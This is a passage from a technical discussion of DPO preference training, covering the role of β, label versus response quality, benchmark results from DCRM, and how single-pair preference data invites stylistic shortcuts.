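DPO favors responses that appear more often as chosen than as rejected. When β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the ideal model reproduces the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become.

The formula doesn't impose that limit at the usual, much smaller β. Suppose 60% of chosen responses are correct, compared with 50% of rejected responses and 50% of the reference model's responses. With β = 1, the ideal model is correct 60% of the time. Setting β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the ideal model is correct 98% of the time. Real training stops well before that point, but the example shows that a model can in principle become better than the responses it learns from. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025)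 reports experimental evidence that preference training can succeed even when the chosen responses are weak.

### Labels and responses

Ivison and colleagues concluded from the Tulu 2.5 experiments that the quality of the preference labels matters more than the quality of the responses. This is mostly compatible with Pan and colleagues' conclusion, although it sounds like the opposite. A label decides which response in a pair becomes the chosen one, so better labels raise the quality of the chosen responses even if the set of responses stays the same. In their first experiment, Pan and colleagues also kept the same five responses to each prompt and changed only the selection.

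Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, provide a more direct test of labels. They used about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts to build several datasets for DPO. In three of them, one model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In the other two, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B wrote one response each. Either the reward model picked the winner, or Gemma's response always won because Gemma is the stronger model. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard:

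| Source of responses | How they picked the winner | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model being trained | Reward model | 22.4 / 16.7 | 22.8 / 18.9 |
| Gemma | Reward model | 15.9 / 11.6 | 24.6 / 15.9 |
| Mistral | Reward model | 15.5 / 10.4 | 19.4 / 16.0 |
| Gemma and Mistral | Reward model | 14.1 / 10.6 | 20.0 / 13.6 |
| Gemma and Mistral | Gemma always wins | 13.3 / 6.7 | 10.3 / 14.9 |
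| Starting model | – | 12.6 / 8.9 | 14.2 / 10.9 |

The last two datasets contain the same responses and differ in only about 30% of their labels. With Llama-3.2-1B, always marking Gemma's response as preferred cut the AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.7 points, to below the starting model's. Labels can therefore matter a great deal, but changing a label also swaps the chosen and rejected responses, so this result also fits Pan and colleagues' explanation.

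The claims conflict only if "the quality of the responses" means the quality of both responses in a pair when the labels are equally reliable. Pan and colleagues' experiment with constant gaps comes closer to testing that case than a comparison of existing datasets does, and it suggests that response quality matters a lot for chat.

Huang and Goyal's results also show that the order of datasets can change even when the prompts stay the same. For Llama-2-7B, the model's own responses work best on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma's responses work best on AlpacaEval 2, and the model's own work best on Arena-Hard. Kendall's tau between the two benchmarks' rankings of the five datasets is only 0.2 for that model.

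### Many models or a single pair

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (October 2026) found a more consistent ranking of datasets. They started with the preference data for OLMo-2-1B, in which an AI judge ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced every chosen response with one from Qwen3-4B and every rejected response with one from the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. This method needs no judge because it assumes that the larger model's answer is better.

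They trained six models on each version and tuned the learning rate and β on separate tests. The original data raised the average score of all six models, while the single-pair data lowered it for half of them and improved it little or not at all for the others. Using other pairs of models did not fix this. With OLMo-2-1B itself, the original data added 4.8 points on four tests, while the single-pair datasets on average lowered the score by 0.1.

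Curci and colleagues attribute this to differences in style. If a share p_c of the larger model's answers has some feature, such as a bulleted list, and a share p_r of the smaller model's does, then a rule based only on that feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

If the shares are 90% and 30%, for example, the rule is right 80% of the time even though it ignores the content. More data from the same pair of models does not remove this shortcut. The chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs in the Qwen3 data, compared with 55% in the original data.

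When responses come from many models, the same feature appears in both chosen and rejected responses, which weakens the shortcut. To test this, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, and used the models' benchmark scores to decide which response to prefer. Three of the four models they trained had a higher average gain with this data than with single-pair data. The gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma-2-2B but stayed close to zero for Mistral-7B. The judge-ranked data still did much better, so variety among the models explains only part of its advantage.
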